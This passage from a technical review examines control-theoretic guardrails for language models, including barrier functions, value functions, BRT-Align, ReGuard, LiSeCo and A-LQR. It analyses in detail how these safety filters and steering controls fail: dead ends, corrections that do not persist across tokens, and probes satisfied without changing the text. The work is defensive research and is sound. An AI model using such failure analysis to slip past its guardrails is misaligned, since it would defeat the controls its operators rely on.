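| | | | stomach | 0.20 | −0.2 |

A one-step filter removes every phrase that would make the score negative. Both opening phrases pass, so the model writes "a complete and utter" 70% of the time. The filter then removes both insults and leaves only "teapot", which is harmless but makes no sense. If the filter also requires each phrase to have a probability of at least 5%, to keep the text fluent, no phrase is left. CBF-LLM's set of candidates can become empty in the same way.

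A two-step filter keeps a first phrase only if at least one of its fluent continuations has a positive score. It removes "a complete and utter", so the model writes "not easy to". At the next step, the filter removes "stomach". The chance of a polite and fluent sentence is 24% without a filter, 30% with the one-step filter and 100% with the two-step filter.

A stricter barrier condition can make things worse. If "My neighbour is" scores 0.2 and the next score must be at least 80% of that, the minimum is 0.16. The filter then removes "not easy to" and always enters the dead end. A barrier condition gives early warning only if the score starts to fall before the dead end.

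### Control-invariant sets

A set C is control-invariant if some allowed action always keeps the system inside it:

for every state x in C, there is an allowed action u such that the next state is also in C

A classifier's safe region need not have this property, because the classifier evaluates only the text so far, not what can follow it. For example, "My neighbour is a complete and utter" is in the safe region, but every fluent continuation is outside it.

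In a small tree, a backward search can find the largest control-invariant set inside the safe region. It removes every dead end, then every state whose safe continuations all lead to removed states, and repeats this until nothing changes. The search grows too fast for real text, since 30 candidate tokens at each step give about 24 million five-token continuations.

The answer also depends on which actions are allowed. LiSeCo can add a vector of any length, so it can always bring the hidden state back into its learned safe set, which makes that set control-invariant. But the correction needed may be so large that the text stops making sense. The question is meaningful only if the correction is limited or the text must remain fluent.

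BarrierSteer's training labels include a form of lookahead, because each token's label depends on the complete answer. Other systems look ahead explicitly by training a value function, which predicts from the current state how well the rest of the text will turn out.

### RE-Control: the average future of the unmodified model

RE-Control, which Kong, Wang and colleagues presented in 2024 in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, trains a value function on hidden states. A reward model scores only the finished answer, and the value function has to satisfy

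V(sₜ) = E[V(sₜ₊₁)] before the end of the answer, and V(sₜ) = r at the end

Here r is the reward and E is the average over the model's random choice of tokens, so V is the average reward the unmodified model would get from the current state. If the reward in the example is the final score, "a complete and utter" has a value of about −0.71 and "not easy to" a value of 0.12.

To create training data, Kong and colleagues had the unmodified model write several answers to each prompt and scored them with a public reward model. They then trained a two- or three-layer network to match each state's value to that of the next state. In principle the state includes everything the model has stored about earlier tokens, but the experiments use only the last layer's hidden state.

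During generation, RE-Control starts with a correction u of zero and repeats this update several times:

u ← u + a ∇V(s + u)

The step size a and the number of updates keep the correction small. RE-Control has no safe set and no threshold, so it pushes every hidden state towards a higher value, even when nothing is wrong.

In the main test, GPT-4 compared model answers to 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour, with the answers that people had preferred. Vicuna-7B won 57.6% of these comparisons without correction, 64.3% with a fixed vector and 75.6% with RE-Control. A decoding method that predicts the final reward from each partial answer reached a similar 74.6%, but it took 32 hours to run the test set, compared with 0.85 hours for RE-Control and 0.60 for the unmodified model. On Falcon-7B, RE-Control raised the win rate from 42.3% to 58.0% and almost tripled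 the running time.

When Kong and colleagues used large steps or many updates, coherence and diversity fell to nearly zero. The value function was trained on hidden states from the unmodified model, so its predictions can be wrong for states far from those. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), a successor to RE-Control that also trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reports consistently better results but still depends on a carefully tuned step size.

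### BRT-Align: the worst point ahead

An average can hide a rare but serious failure. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, instead use the worst point on the path ahead. Their method, BRT-Align, comes from reachability analysis, which determines the states from which a system will enter a failure set. Together these states form the backward reachable tube, the "BRT" in the name. The value function is

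V(zₜ) = the lowest ℓ(z) from token t to the end of the answer

where z is the hidden state at layer 20 and ℓ is 0.5 minus the probability, according to a text classifier, that the text so far is offensive. Karnik and Bansal assume greedy search, so each state has only one future. They collected answers to prompts from BeaverTails and trained a network with the recursion

V(zₜ) = (1 − γ) ℓ(zₜ) + γ min(ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁))

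The number γ determines how far ahead the method looks. Suppose ℓ is 0.4 at every token until an insult lowers it to −0.5. At k tokens before the insult, V is 0.4 − 0.9γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the setting in the experiments, V turns negative 80 tokens before the insult. With γ = 0.9 it turns negative only seven tokens before, and with γ = 0 V is just the current score.

The recursion can also accumulate errors. If the network's fit is off by up to 0.01 at each token, the error in V can grow to 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.99, as large as the whole range of ℓ. This is a worst case, and it gets worse as the horizon gets longer. A simpler version of BRT-Align avoids the recursion by labelling every hidden state with the verdict on the finished text, much as BarrierSteer does.

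If V is above a threshold, BRT-Align leaves the hidden state alone. Otherwise it draws random vectors up to a length R and adds the one that gives the highest V. It does not look for the smallest vector that would raise V above the threshold, although Karnik and Bansal say that it changes the hidden state minimally. For Qwen2-1.5B they set R to 100, while the longest hidden state at that layer had a length of 80, so the added vector can be longer than the hidden state itself.

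They tested the method on prompts that led to offensive answers without correction. The table shows the percentage of these answers that became inoffensive.

| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final verdict | BRT-Align, recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7 | 33.4 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 19.0 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6 | 38.0 | 66.5 | 69.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9 | 16.9 | 28.6 | 54.0 |
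| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3 | 40.4 | 61.0 | 67.4 |

The table may overstate the benefit of looking ahead, which appears large in comparison with SaP, a one-step method. SaP ran with its default settings, whereas Karnik and Bansal tuned RE-Control and BRT-Align on the BeaverTails test set, which was also part of the evaluation. The classifier that provided BRT-Align's training signal also judged the final answers. Used as a detector on Llama2-7B, SaP classified more than 99% of the safe answers as unsafe, so it had not learned a usable boundary for that model.

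The two versions of BRT-Align make a more informative comparison because they share the same network design and correction rule. The recursion clearly helped only on Falcon-7B. The recursive version did raise the alarm earlier, on average at token 7 to 12 depending on the model, compared with token 10 to 29 for the simpler version.

### ReGuard: the best future a guardrail can achieve

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply reachability to agents, which are language models that act in the world. Their guardrail, ReGuard, corrects the agent's actions instead of its hidden states. Its value function is

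V(z) = max over actions a of min( ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)] )

Here z is the guardrail's internal representation of the situation, s′ is the state of the world after the action, and z′ is the next representation. The function ℓ measures the distance from failure, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. Because the maximum means the guardrail will act as well as possible from now on, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest control-invariant set that avoids failure.

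Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to estimate this value by trial and error in a simulator. ReGuard lets an action through if its estimated value is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action estimated to be safest. Unlike a minimal correction, the replacement need not resemble the original action.

In one test, the agent steered a simulated car between obstacles using only a text description. ReGuard alone reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. A policy trained on a language model's verdicts about single actions succeeded in 44.4%, but one trained on verdicts from a controller that knew the exact positions of the car and the obstacles succeeded in 81.9%. One-step training can thus work well if the verdict on each step accounts for what happens later, but such verdicts are hard to obtain.

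Pandya and colleagues also trained a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash, and had a recovery policy take over when it raised an alarm. This barely improved the success rate, even when the recovery policy was one that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs on its own, because the alarm often came too late to avoid the obstacle. This is the clearest experimental example of the dead-end problem, although the problem may matter less for text, which has no momentum and can usually end in a refusal.

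Dead ends can also occur without momentum, as in a shopping test where the agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B removed five items but left more expensive ones in the cart. Each removal lowered the total but used up one of the five allowed. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o without a guardrail. The test is too small to show an advantage over a capable model.

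ReGuard's estimates were too optimistic. In the driving test, ReGuard approved 44% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed to keep the car safe. The method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, and many tasks have no such simulator.

### Whose future the value function predicts

A value function describes the future under a particular policy. The value function in RE-Control assumes that the unmodified model will write the rest of the answer, the one in BRT-Align assumes that this model will always choose the most probable token, and the one in ReGuard assumes that the guardrail will keep intervening.

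Suppose "stomach" in the example now has a probability of 0.8 and "live next to" only 0.2. The value of "not easy to" is then −0.12 by RE-Control's definition and −0.2 by BRT-Align's. It is 0.1 by ReGuard's definition, because a filter can still remove "stomach". RE-Control and BRT-Align would therefore push the model away from a phrase that a filter could have continued safely.

BRT-Align's assumption can also hide a danger. With the original probabilities, its value for "not easy to" is 0.1 because "live next to" is the most probable continuation, but a model that draws tokens at random would still write "stomach" one time in five.

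Karnik and Bansal define the tube as the states from which no correction can prevent failure, but they compute it for a model that receives no corrections. A negative value therefore means that the answer will turn harmful if nobody intervenes, and doesn't show whether an intervention would work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the hidden states of the first few tokens to predict whether a given steering attempt will succeed.

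The standard remedy is policy iteration, which means estimating the value of the current policy, improving the policy, collecting new data from it and repeating. Kong and colleagues stop after one round so that the corrected model stays close to the original. Further rounds would make the value function fit the corrected model better, but each would require generating and scoring new answers.

### Feedback between layers

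Another group of methods treats the model's layers as the time steps. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use PID control, a standard technique in industry that combines three terms:

u = K_P × (current error) + K_I × (sum of past errors) + K_D × (change in the error)

The error at a layer is the average hidden state on desired text minus the average on undesired text. Nguyen and colleagues show that ActAdd and similar methods use only the first term, which leaves some error. Suppose each layer pushes the hidden state 1 unit away from the target, and the correction removes half of the current error. The error settles at 2, where the correction cancels the push. The second term keeps growing as long as an error remains, so it can remove this leftover error. It can also overshoot, which the third term reduces. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the leftover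 error persisted with the first term alone and nearly disappeared with all three.

PID control uses past and present errors but does not predict future ones. The method also computes its vectors in advance from average hidden states, so the vectors do not adjust to errors in a particular answer.

### Planning across layers

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, by Skifstad, Yang and Chou, proposes A-LQR, a method that plans ahead. It approximates each layer by a linear map and uses the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared corrections over all layers.

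Suppose the error is 1, each of the next two layers doubles it, and a correction is possible after each. The aim is to end with no error while keeping the sum of the squared corrections as small as possible. Removing the whole error after the first layer takes a correction of 2, for a sum of 4. Waiting until after the second takes a correction of 4, for a sum of 16. The smallest possible sum is 3.2, which comes from correcting by 1.6 and then by 0.8. LiSeCo would not find this solution because it must satisfy its constraint at every layer separately.

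LQR finds such solutions by working backwards from the last layer, which yields a matrix Kₖ for each layer k. The correction is

uₖ = (βₖ − vₖ·zₖ) Kₖvₖ

where vₖ is the direction from undesired to desired text, vₖ·zₖ measures how far the hidden state lies along it, and βₖ is the target. The length of the correction depends on the current hidden state, but its direction is the same for every prompt. Unlike a safety filter, A-LQR also pulls back a hidden state that is already beyond the target.

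The linear approximation is imperfect, and its errors can build up from layer to layer. Skifstad and colleagues prove the bound

‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖ ‖δ₁‖ + Σ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ (‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖²)

The sum runs over the layers before k. δₖ is the deviation from the planned path, εᵢ is the mismatch between the planned path and what layer i does, and Lᵢ measures how strongly the layer curves. Φ describes how much the following layers, with their corrections, shrink or amplify an error. If every layer adds an error of 0.1 and the next one shrinks the accumulated error by 20%, the total never exceeds 0.5. If each layer instead amplifies it by 10%, the total after 32 layers is about 20.

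In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed within the bound, although Skifstad and colleagues had to estimate the curvature from samples. The linear maps for different prompts were more alike in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. The bound covers one pass through the model and doesn't account for errors that accumulate from token to token.

The main safety test measured the percentage of toxic continuations for 1,000 prompts, averaged over five runs. Mean-AcT uses only the first PID term, and PID-AcT uses all three. Skifstad and colleagues also built Setpoint PID, a version that responds to the current hidden state and has the same target as A-LQR.

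| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50 | 0.72 | 3.64 |
| PID-AcT | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
| ODESteer | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Setpoint PID | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| A-LQR | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The extra PID terms made little difference here, although Nguyen and colleagues reported that these terms consistently help. A-LQR had the lowest rate on all three models. Its lead over setpoint PID is the best evidence that planning helps, because both methods aim for the same target and Skifstad and colleagues tuned both. But A-LQR's text also had slightly higher perplexity on each model, so part of the lead may come from a stronger push. On Qwen-2.5-32B, the two rates were 0.22% and 0.28%, too close to tell the methods apart.

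### Compute and fair comparisons

Looking ahead can be fast, because a value function makes one prediction instead of searching through possible continuations. In Karnik and Bansal's timings on Qwen2-1.5B, an average answer took 0.79 seconds with BRT-Align, 1.56 with SaP and 3.03 with RE-Control, mainly because SaP and RE-Control take many gradient steps to find a correction, while BRT-Align only evaluates a batch of random vectors. A-LQR does its heavy calculations before generation and then needs little more than a weighted sum at each layer, though preparing and storing its matrices takes a lot of memory. ReGuard has to run a second language model to check the agent's actions.

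None of these studies compares one-step correction with lookahead over tokens under equal conditions. The comparison between A-LQR and setpoint PID comes close, but it concerns layers rather than tokens. BRT-Align would allow a direct test, because setting γ to 0 turns its value function into a classifier of the current state. One could train the value function with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 on the same data, limit both versions to corrections of the same length, and have an independent judge score the answers.

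## What each system treats as its state

A method that predicts a system's behavior, or is meant to keep the system inside a set, needs a description of how the system changes from one step to the next. In control theory, that description starts with the state, a variable whose present value, together with the input, determines its next value. A car's position alone is not a state, because a parked car and a speeding one can be at the same spot and will be far apart a second later. If the system is random, the state and the input only have to determine the probabilities of the next value.

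The barrier condition requires this kind of state because a controller can limit how much the barrier function decreases only if it can compute the function's next value from the current state and its own input. The table compares the main systems by what they use as the state and how they model its changes over time.

| System | State | Unit of time | Control input | Dynamics | Source of the safe set | What the theorem covers |
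|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | Hidden state after each layer | Layer | Vector added at each corrected layer | The model's own layers, left out of the problem it solves | Linear probes trained on labelled texts | Probe score right after each correction |
| A-LQR | Hidden state after each layer | Layer | Vector added at each layer | Layers approximated as linear | None; it aims for a target | Deviation from the planned path in one pass |
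| SaP | Hidden state at one layer | Token | Vector found by gradient steps | None used | Facets trained on safe and unsafe examples | No guarantee that the steps reach the set |
| BarrierSteer | Hidden state at layer 20 | Token | Movement from the last hidden state to the next | Assumed: no drift, direct control | Neural barriers trained on labelled answers | Barrier condition within the assumed model |
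| BRT-Align | Hidden state at layer 20 | Token | Random vector with the best predicted value | Learned indirectly, through a value function | Classifier for offensive text | States that lead to failure, if the value function is exact |
| CBF-LLM | Whole text | Token | Change to the token probabilities | Known: append the token | Sentiment classifier | Classifier's score, while some token passes |
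| Hu and colleagues' filter | Learned summary of the user's messages | Turn | User's message, which the filter can block | Learned | Predictor trained on GPT-4o's scores | Safety of replies, if the learned parts are exact |
| ODESteer | Hidden state during one correction | Continuous, restarting at each token | Direction of the correction | Chosen by the designer | Ratio of desired to undesired examples | Barrier value along one correction |
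| Silvestre and colleagues | Hidden states at all positions | Continuous depth | Motion of the first position | Continuous approximation of the layers | Any smooth toxicity score that meets mild conditions | Toxicity score in one pass, for almost all parameters |

*Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) reports that most work combining control theory with language models uses discrete steps rather than continuous time. Six of the nine systems take a single hidden state as their state. The term "hidden state" comes from neural networks, and whether such a vector passes the control theorist's test for a state depends on the unit of time.

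### What a single hidden state leaves out

For each token, every layer of a transformer computes a key vector and a value vector from its input, and the model stores them in the key–value cache. When the next token arrives, each layer compares it with the stored keys of all earlier positions and mixes in the corresponding values. The next hidden state therefore depends on the whole cache and on which token the model sampled, not only on the previous hidden state at one layer.

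A thought experiment shows that one hidden state cannot replace the cache. Suppose a controller moves the layer-20 hidden states of a soup recipe and a poison recipe to the same vector p, and the model then picks "add" as the next token in both cases. If p were a complete state, the next hidden states would also be equal. They will generally differ, because the model computes each from the cached keys and values of its own recipe. An uncorrected hidden state might in principle contain enough information to identify the whole text, but the correction has removed the difference between these two.

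Tran and colleagues start with a complete description, the user's query plus the answer so far, which they call the "prefix state". Each prefix produces a hidden state and leads at random to the next prefix. They then apply the control model to the hidden state alone. Karnik and Bansal explicitly make the same simplification. They write that the cache is an exact state, but that it grows with every token and is impractical for safety analysis. They replace it with one vector from layer 20, which they call a "partially observable abstraction", and assume greedy search so that the next token isn't chosen at random.

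The hidden state works better as a state when each layer is treated as a time step. While the model processes its newest token, the keys and values of all earlier positions are already fixed. Given these, the newest position's hidden state after one layer determines its hidden state after the next. LiSeCo uses this hidden state as its state, which is therefore complete for a single pass, though the fixed keys and values change with the next token. Silvestre and colleagues have to include every position in the state, because their controller changes the first position's hidden state during the pass and affects the last position only through attention.

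### Why a correction at one layer does not persist

The structure of the transformer also determines what happens to a correction after the model has chosen a token. Write h(ℓ, t) for the hidden state that layer ℓ produces at position t, with h(0, t) as the embedding of the token itself. A layer can use its inputs at all positions up to t, so

h(ℓ, t) = F_ℓ( h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t) )

Suppose a controller adds a vector c to h(20, t). The corrected vector goes into layer 21, the result goes into layer 22, and so on until the model chooses token t+1. The hidden state at layer 20 for this new token depends on the outputs of layer 19, which depend on those of layer 18, and so on down to the embeddings. The corrected vector is not among them, since it entered the computation only above layer 20. Therefore

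h(20, t+1) = G(x₁, …, xₜ₊₁)

where x₁ to xₜ₊₁ are the tokens so far and G stands for the first 20 layers of the unmodified model. The correction can affect this hidden state only by changing which token the model picked. The same holds for every earlier correction at layer 20. Before each new correction, the hidden state there is exactly what the uncorrected model would compute for the same text.

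For example, suppose the barrier value at one token is −0.4 and a correction raises it to 0.1. If the model writes "the" with or without the correction, the value at the next position, before any further correction, is the same in both cases, say −0.5. If the correction changes the token from "Sure" to "Sorry", the next value may well be positive, but the improvement comes from the new text. A car, by contrast, is still slower a second after it brakes. When only one layer is corrected, its hidden states stay in the learned safe set only because the controller acts again whenever the next one falls outside.

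Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, while trying to change the persona of Llama-3.1-8B. At every token, a controller pushed the hidden state at layer 24 or 28 towards the target persona. In three of the four set-ups, with five samples each, the change over the next pass was 98% to 100% as large as the push and pointed almost directly away from the target. In the fourth, the push was much weaker, and the change was 1.64 times as large as the push and pointed less clearly away from the target.

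Sun and colleagues attribute this to a "restoring force" in the model, and leave open whether it also occurs in the early and middle layers. The derivation gives a simpler explanation for any single layer. The new hidden state never contained the push, so nothing had to cancel it. The derivation also suggests that the fourth set-up differs because the hidden states of neighbouring tokens differ even without a push, and this difference matters more when the push is small.

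Non-persistence conflicts with BRT-Align's dynamics, which assume that the next hidden state follows from the corrected one. BRT-Align's value function also rates a corrected vector as if the model would continue from that vector, but the first 20 layers continue from the existing text instead. Under greedy search, a correction too small to change the chosen token has no effect on the next hidden state at layer 20, while a slightly larger one may change it abruptly.

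BarrierSteer has a different problem, because it measures the model's proposed movement from the previous corrected state. In the earlier one-dimensional example, values up to 1 were safe and a correction with α = 0.01 changed 1.4 to 0.496. If the model produces 1.4 again at the next token, the formula gives a proposed movement of 0.904 towards danger. The model's own hidden state has not moved, and the 0.904 is just the size of the previous correction. The controller then moves the state to 0.492. If the model keeps producing 1.4, the corrected value falls by 0.004 per token and reaches 0.1 after 100 tokens. The correction grows from about 0.9 to 1.3 over that time, even though the model's own state is still 1.4.

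### What remains in the higher layers

After a correction at layer 20, layer 21 turns the corrected vector into a key and a value, which the model stores for later tokens to use. The correction can therefore influence the text many tokens later, but a barrier at layer 20 cannot measure the accumulated effect in the layers above. Sun and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kang and colleagues that identifies such stored keys and values as a cause of failure when people steer a model through several turns of dialogue.

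These traces matter more when a system corrects many layers. In its main experiments, LiSeCo corrects the layers from about the eighth upwards. The lowest corrected layer still starts afresh at each token, for the reason just derived. At the layers above it, the next token's hidden state depends on earlier corrections through the stored keys and values. The attention weights determine how strongly those corrections affect the new state, and the effect may not be enough to satisfy the probes, so LiSeCo checks every corrected layer again.

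None of this affects LiSeCo's theorem. Cheng and Amo Alonso dropped the layer dynamics from the problem they solve, so the theorem does not cover how activations change from layer to layer and does not require a complete state.

### BarrierSteer's model without drift

BarrierSteer does make a claim about motion. Its model is

dh/dt = u

with no drift and direct control over every number in the hidden state. A hidden state that obeys this equation stays where it is until the controller moves it, so an input of zero keeps it in any set it starts in. In discrete steps, a controller can hold any set that contains at least one point p, by choosing u = p − h at each step and thereby resetting the state to p.

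This makes the barrier condition easy to satisfy and therefore uninformative. Finding a control barrier function for a car is an achievement because it shows that the brakes are strong enough to keep the car safe starting from any state in the set. In the driftless model, any smooth function, even a network with random weights, meets the condition everywhere inside its safe set. The theorem would be the same if a completely different model replaced the transformer. The condition does provide a rule for the correction.

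The derivation above gives a more accurate model, in which the hidden state after correction at token t+1 is G(x₁, …, xₜ₊₁) + cₜ₊₁. The controller can still replace this vector with any other, so it can still keep the state in any set. Modeling the hidden state more accurately would therefore not make the guarantee more informative. The difficult part is how the correction changes the tokens, which the driftless model leaves out.

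Tran and colleagues respond to the objection in their revised paper, writing that they do not assume the model "globally describes transformer decoding over an entire trajectory". They use it as a local, one-step approximation for choosing a direction near the current hidden state, and BarrierSteer re-evaluates the barriers at every token. They add that similar approximations have worked in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step.

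The reply is a fair defence of the algorithm, since a correction rule can work well even if the reasoning behind it is loose. But accepting it means dropping the claim that the set is invariant over a whole answer. The comparison with diffusion models is also limited. A diffusion model's correction persists because each step takes the previous step's corrected result as input, whereas layer 20 of a language model recomputes its hidden state from the text. There is also no continuous path between the hidden states of two tokens, so a local approximation can't be made more accurate by taking smaller steps.

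The barrier's gradient is still a sensible direction to push the hidden state, and using it requires no dynamics. One could keep BarrierSteer's barriers, drop the previous state, and find the smallest change to the current hidden state that raises the estimated barrier value to zero. Comparing this rule with BarrierSteer's would show whether the part borrowed from dynamics improves the results.

### The text, the cache or a summary

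A designer who wants a more complete state could choose the text, as Miyaoka and Inoue do in CBF-LLM because the entire text so far determines the probabilities of the next token. The dynamics are known exactly, since each step appends one token. The text is also small, since 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 take about 2 kilobytes at 17 bits each. Safety is easiest to define on text because people can read and judge it. The main disadvantage is that text has no gradient, so CBF-LLM has to try candidate tokens one by one.

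The text is a complete state only if nobody changes the model's internal computation, or if every change can be repeated exactly. BRT-Align adds random vectors, so one would also need to know which vectors it added. The key-value cache avoids this problem because it contains the effects of earlier corrections. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) and *DNAlign* (2026) both build the state from all the stored keys and values and the model's current output.

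The key-value cache is a complete state, but it is large. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token, for a total of 65,536 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 in one hidden state. After 1,000 tokens, the cache holds about 66 million numbers, or 131 megabytes at two bytes each. A barrier function on the cache would have to accept an input that grows with every token, and its training labels would still have to come from judgements about the text.

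It is also hard to tell which parts of the cache matter. Sun and colleagues took a model playing a terse nurse and replaced parts of its cache with those from a run in which it played an anxious programming student. The replaced values closely matched the student's in every case, but the effect on the text varied by layer. Replacing layers 1 to 8 produced none of the student's typical phrases. Replacing layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 per 100 words, and replacing layers 21 to 31 produced 10.5 but made the text very repetitive. The experiment used one pair of personas and ten short samples per setting, so the exact layers may not carry over to safety. Still, a safe set that weighted every part of the cache equally would probably work poorly.

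Training a barrier on a learned summary is practical because the summary has a fixed size. Hu and colleagues' dialogue state meets the formal test for a state by construction, but only for their learned system, because it leaves out the model's actual replies.

The hidden state at layer 20 is also a summary, although nobody trained it to be one. When control engineers can measure only part of a system, they commonly estimate the rest from a series of measurements. A network that reads the hidden states of many tokens in order could do the same for a language model. It would also test whether the latest hidden state is a complete state, because if it were, the earlier ones would not improve the prediction of what comes next.

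## Whether safe hidden states mean safe text

A barrier function labels vectors inside the model, but users see only the text. Inferring that an answer is acceptable because its hidden states are in the learned safe set requires several claims to be true, and the theorems cover only some of them.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The corrected hidden state is in the learned safe set | Proved for LiSeCo. Proved for BarrierSteer only if the state moves continuously. Not guaranteed for SaP |
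| The learned safe set recognises acceptable text | Accuracy on labelled examples |
| The later layers respond to the correction | An assumption in LiSeCo's Lemma C.1 |
| The random choice of tokens does not undo the correction | Unproved for hidden states. CBF-LLM checks every token it might draw |
| Acceptable steps add up to an acceptable answer | Unproved for hidden states. CBF-LLM's classifier scores the whole text |

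The intended safe set contains the hidden states that really lead to acceptable text. If the learned safe set lay entirely inside it, every claim after the first would follow. Stating the claims separately shows where the two sets can differ.

Even the first claim can depend on the model's starting state. Singh and colleagues point out that an operator can check from the prompt, before generation begins, whether the starting state meets the conditions of their theorem. Their guarantee doesn't cover prompts that fail this check, and they leave open what to do with them. Adversarial prompts are probably the most likely to fail. LiSeCo avoids this problem because its formula works from any starting state.

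### Lemma C.1

In an appendix, Cheng and Amo Alonso give a condition under which control over a hidden state becomes control over the text. Let f(h) be the probe's score at some layer, R(h) the output that the remaining layers produce from h, and a the function that scores this output, for example for toxicity. Lemma C.1 requires

f(h) = a(R(h)) for every h in ℝᵈ

where ℝᵈ is the whole space of hidden states. If this holds, keeping the probe's score below 0.005 also keeps the toxicity of the text below 0.005. The proof is short, because the condition makes the two scores the same function.

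The lemma's condition is very strong. A linear probe depends on the hidden state h only through the weighted sum w·h, so moving h at right angles to w leaves the probe's score unchanged. In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w. The lemma applies only if no movement in any of these directions, however large, changes the toxicity of the text. The same function must also be right for every prompt, even though the next tokens depend on the stored keys and values as well as on h.

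The condition can't hold with greedy search, because the toxicity score jumps wherever the text changes, while the probe's score varies continuously. The average toxicity score over randomly sampled answers can vary continuously, so the condition could hold for that average. The lemma would then limit only the average toxicity, not the toxicity of any single answer.

Safety requires a much weaker condition than the lemma does. It would be enough if every corrected state with an acceptable probe score led to acceptable text, even if the scores were inaccurate as probabilities and the probe rejected many harmless states. Cheng and Amo Alonso do not prove this condition either.

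### A probe that reads what later layers ignore

A correction can satisfy the probe without affecting the text. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, x and y. The entry x determines whether the model complies with a harmful request, and the later layers produce harmful text whenever x is positive. The entry y records whether the conversation is about weapons, and the later layers don't use it.

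In the training data, every harmful text is about weapons and every harmless one is about something else. The harmful texts have the hidden state (2, 2) and the harmless ones (−2, −2). A probe with weights (0, 1), which uses only the second coordinate, y, classifies all of them correctly.

Now the model produces the state (2, 2), and the limit on the probe's score is 0.5. The smallest correction moves the state to (2, 0), which is in the learned safe set. The later layers still receive x = 2, so they compute the same token probabilities. The model therefore writes the same harmful text, even though the theorem holds and the probe has perfect accuracy on its data.

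A trained probe will more often mix the two entries. Suppose the harmful training examples are (1, 4) and (3, 4), and the harmless ones are (−1, −4) and (−3, −4). The plane with the widest margin has weights in proportion to (1, 4), because y separates the classes by a larger distance. With the weights set to exactly (1, 4), LiSeCo's formula corrects the state (3, 4) as follows:

| Limit on the probe's score | Corrected state | Text |
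|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.88, −0.47) | harmful |
| 0.005 | (1.57, −1.72) | harmful |
| 10⁻⁸ | (0.80, −4.80) | harmful |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | (−0.01, −8.06) | acceptable |

A stricter limit moves x in the right direction, but most of each correction changes y. By the time the text becomes acceptable, y is twice as far from zero as in any training example. Something similar may explain why Michaelov and colleagues had to set the limit to 10⁻⁸ to change the language of a text.

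### The setting and the output

Real models show a milder form of the same mismatch. Cheng and Amo Alonso varied LiSeCo's target score from 0.01 to 0.99 and counted how many continuations were toxic, negative or English. The share of texts with the attribute rose with the target for every model and task but did not equal it, a relation they describe as "monotonic, but not identity". If the probe's score were the true probability, a target of 0.3 would produce the attribute in about 30% of the texts. An operator can therefore adjust the target to get more or less of an attribute, but has to find out by experiment how much each setting produces.

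The dial also has a limited range. For language, its output ranged from almost no English to almost only English. The range was narrower for sentiment and narrowest for toxicity, and on both tasks some continuations kept the unwanted attribute even at the most extreme setting. Disagreement between classifiers cannot explain this, because the same classifiers that judged the output for sentiment and toxicity also supplied the probes' training labels.

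Probe accuracy doesn't explain it either, since the toxicity probes were more accurate than the sentiment probes. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that even when a linear probe can read an attribute from a model's hidden states, steering along the same direction may not fully control it. This is a problem for a safety method because toxicity, the attribute closest to harm among the three, responded least.

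### Text unlike the training data

Cheng and Amo Alonso also tested the Spanish task on texts unlike the probes' training data, which were sentences from news, travel guides and textbooks. They took 100 English passages each from poems, proceedings of the European Parliament and computer code, and kept the limit at 0.005. The table shows the average probability, according to a language classifier, that the continuation was in Spanish.

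| Source of the prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama's and Mistral's results barely fell on poems and speeches and fell slightly on code. Gemma's result fell on every new source, to 0.287 on code. The classifier may have had trouble with code because the keywords are English even when the comments are Spanish, but it gave the other two models high scores there. Gemma is the smallest of the three models, and the experiment cannot show whether its size or some other feature caused the drop.

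Strictly speaking, the theorem about the probe's score holds for any input, although Cheng and Amo Alonso write that their theoretical guarantees hold for data like the training data. How often a state with the required score leads to Spanish text varies from cell to cell.

An operator cannot reliably tell in advance whether a correction will work. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, early predictions of steering success on concepts absent from the training data reached a macro-F1 score of only about 0.7 out of 1.

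### States that no prompt produces

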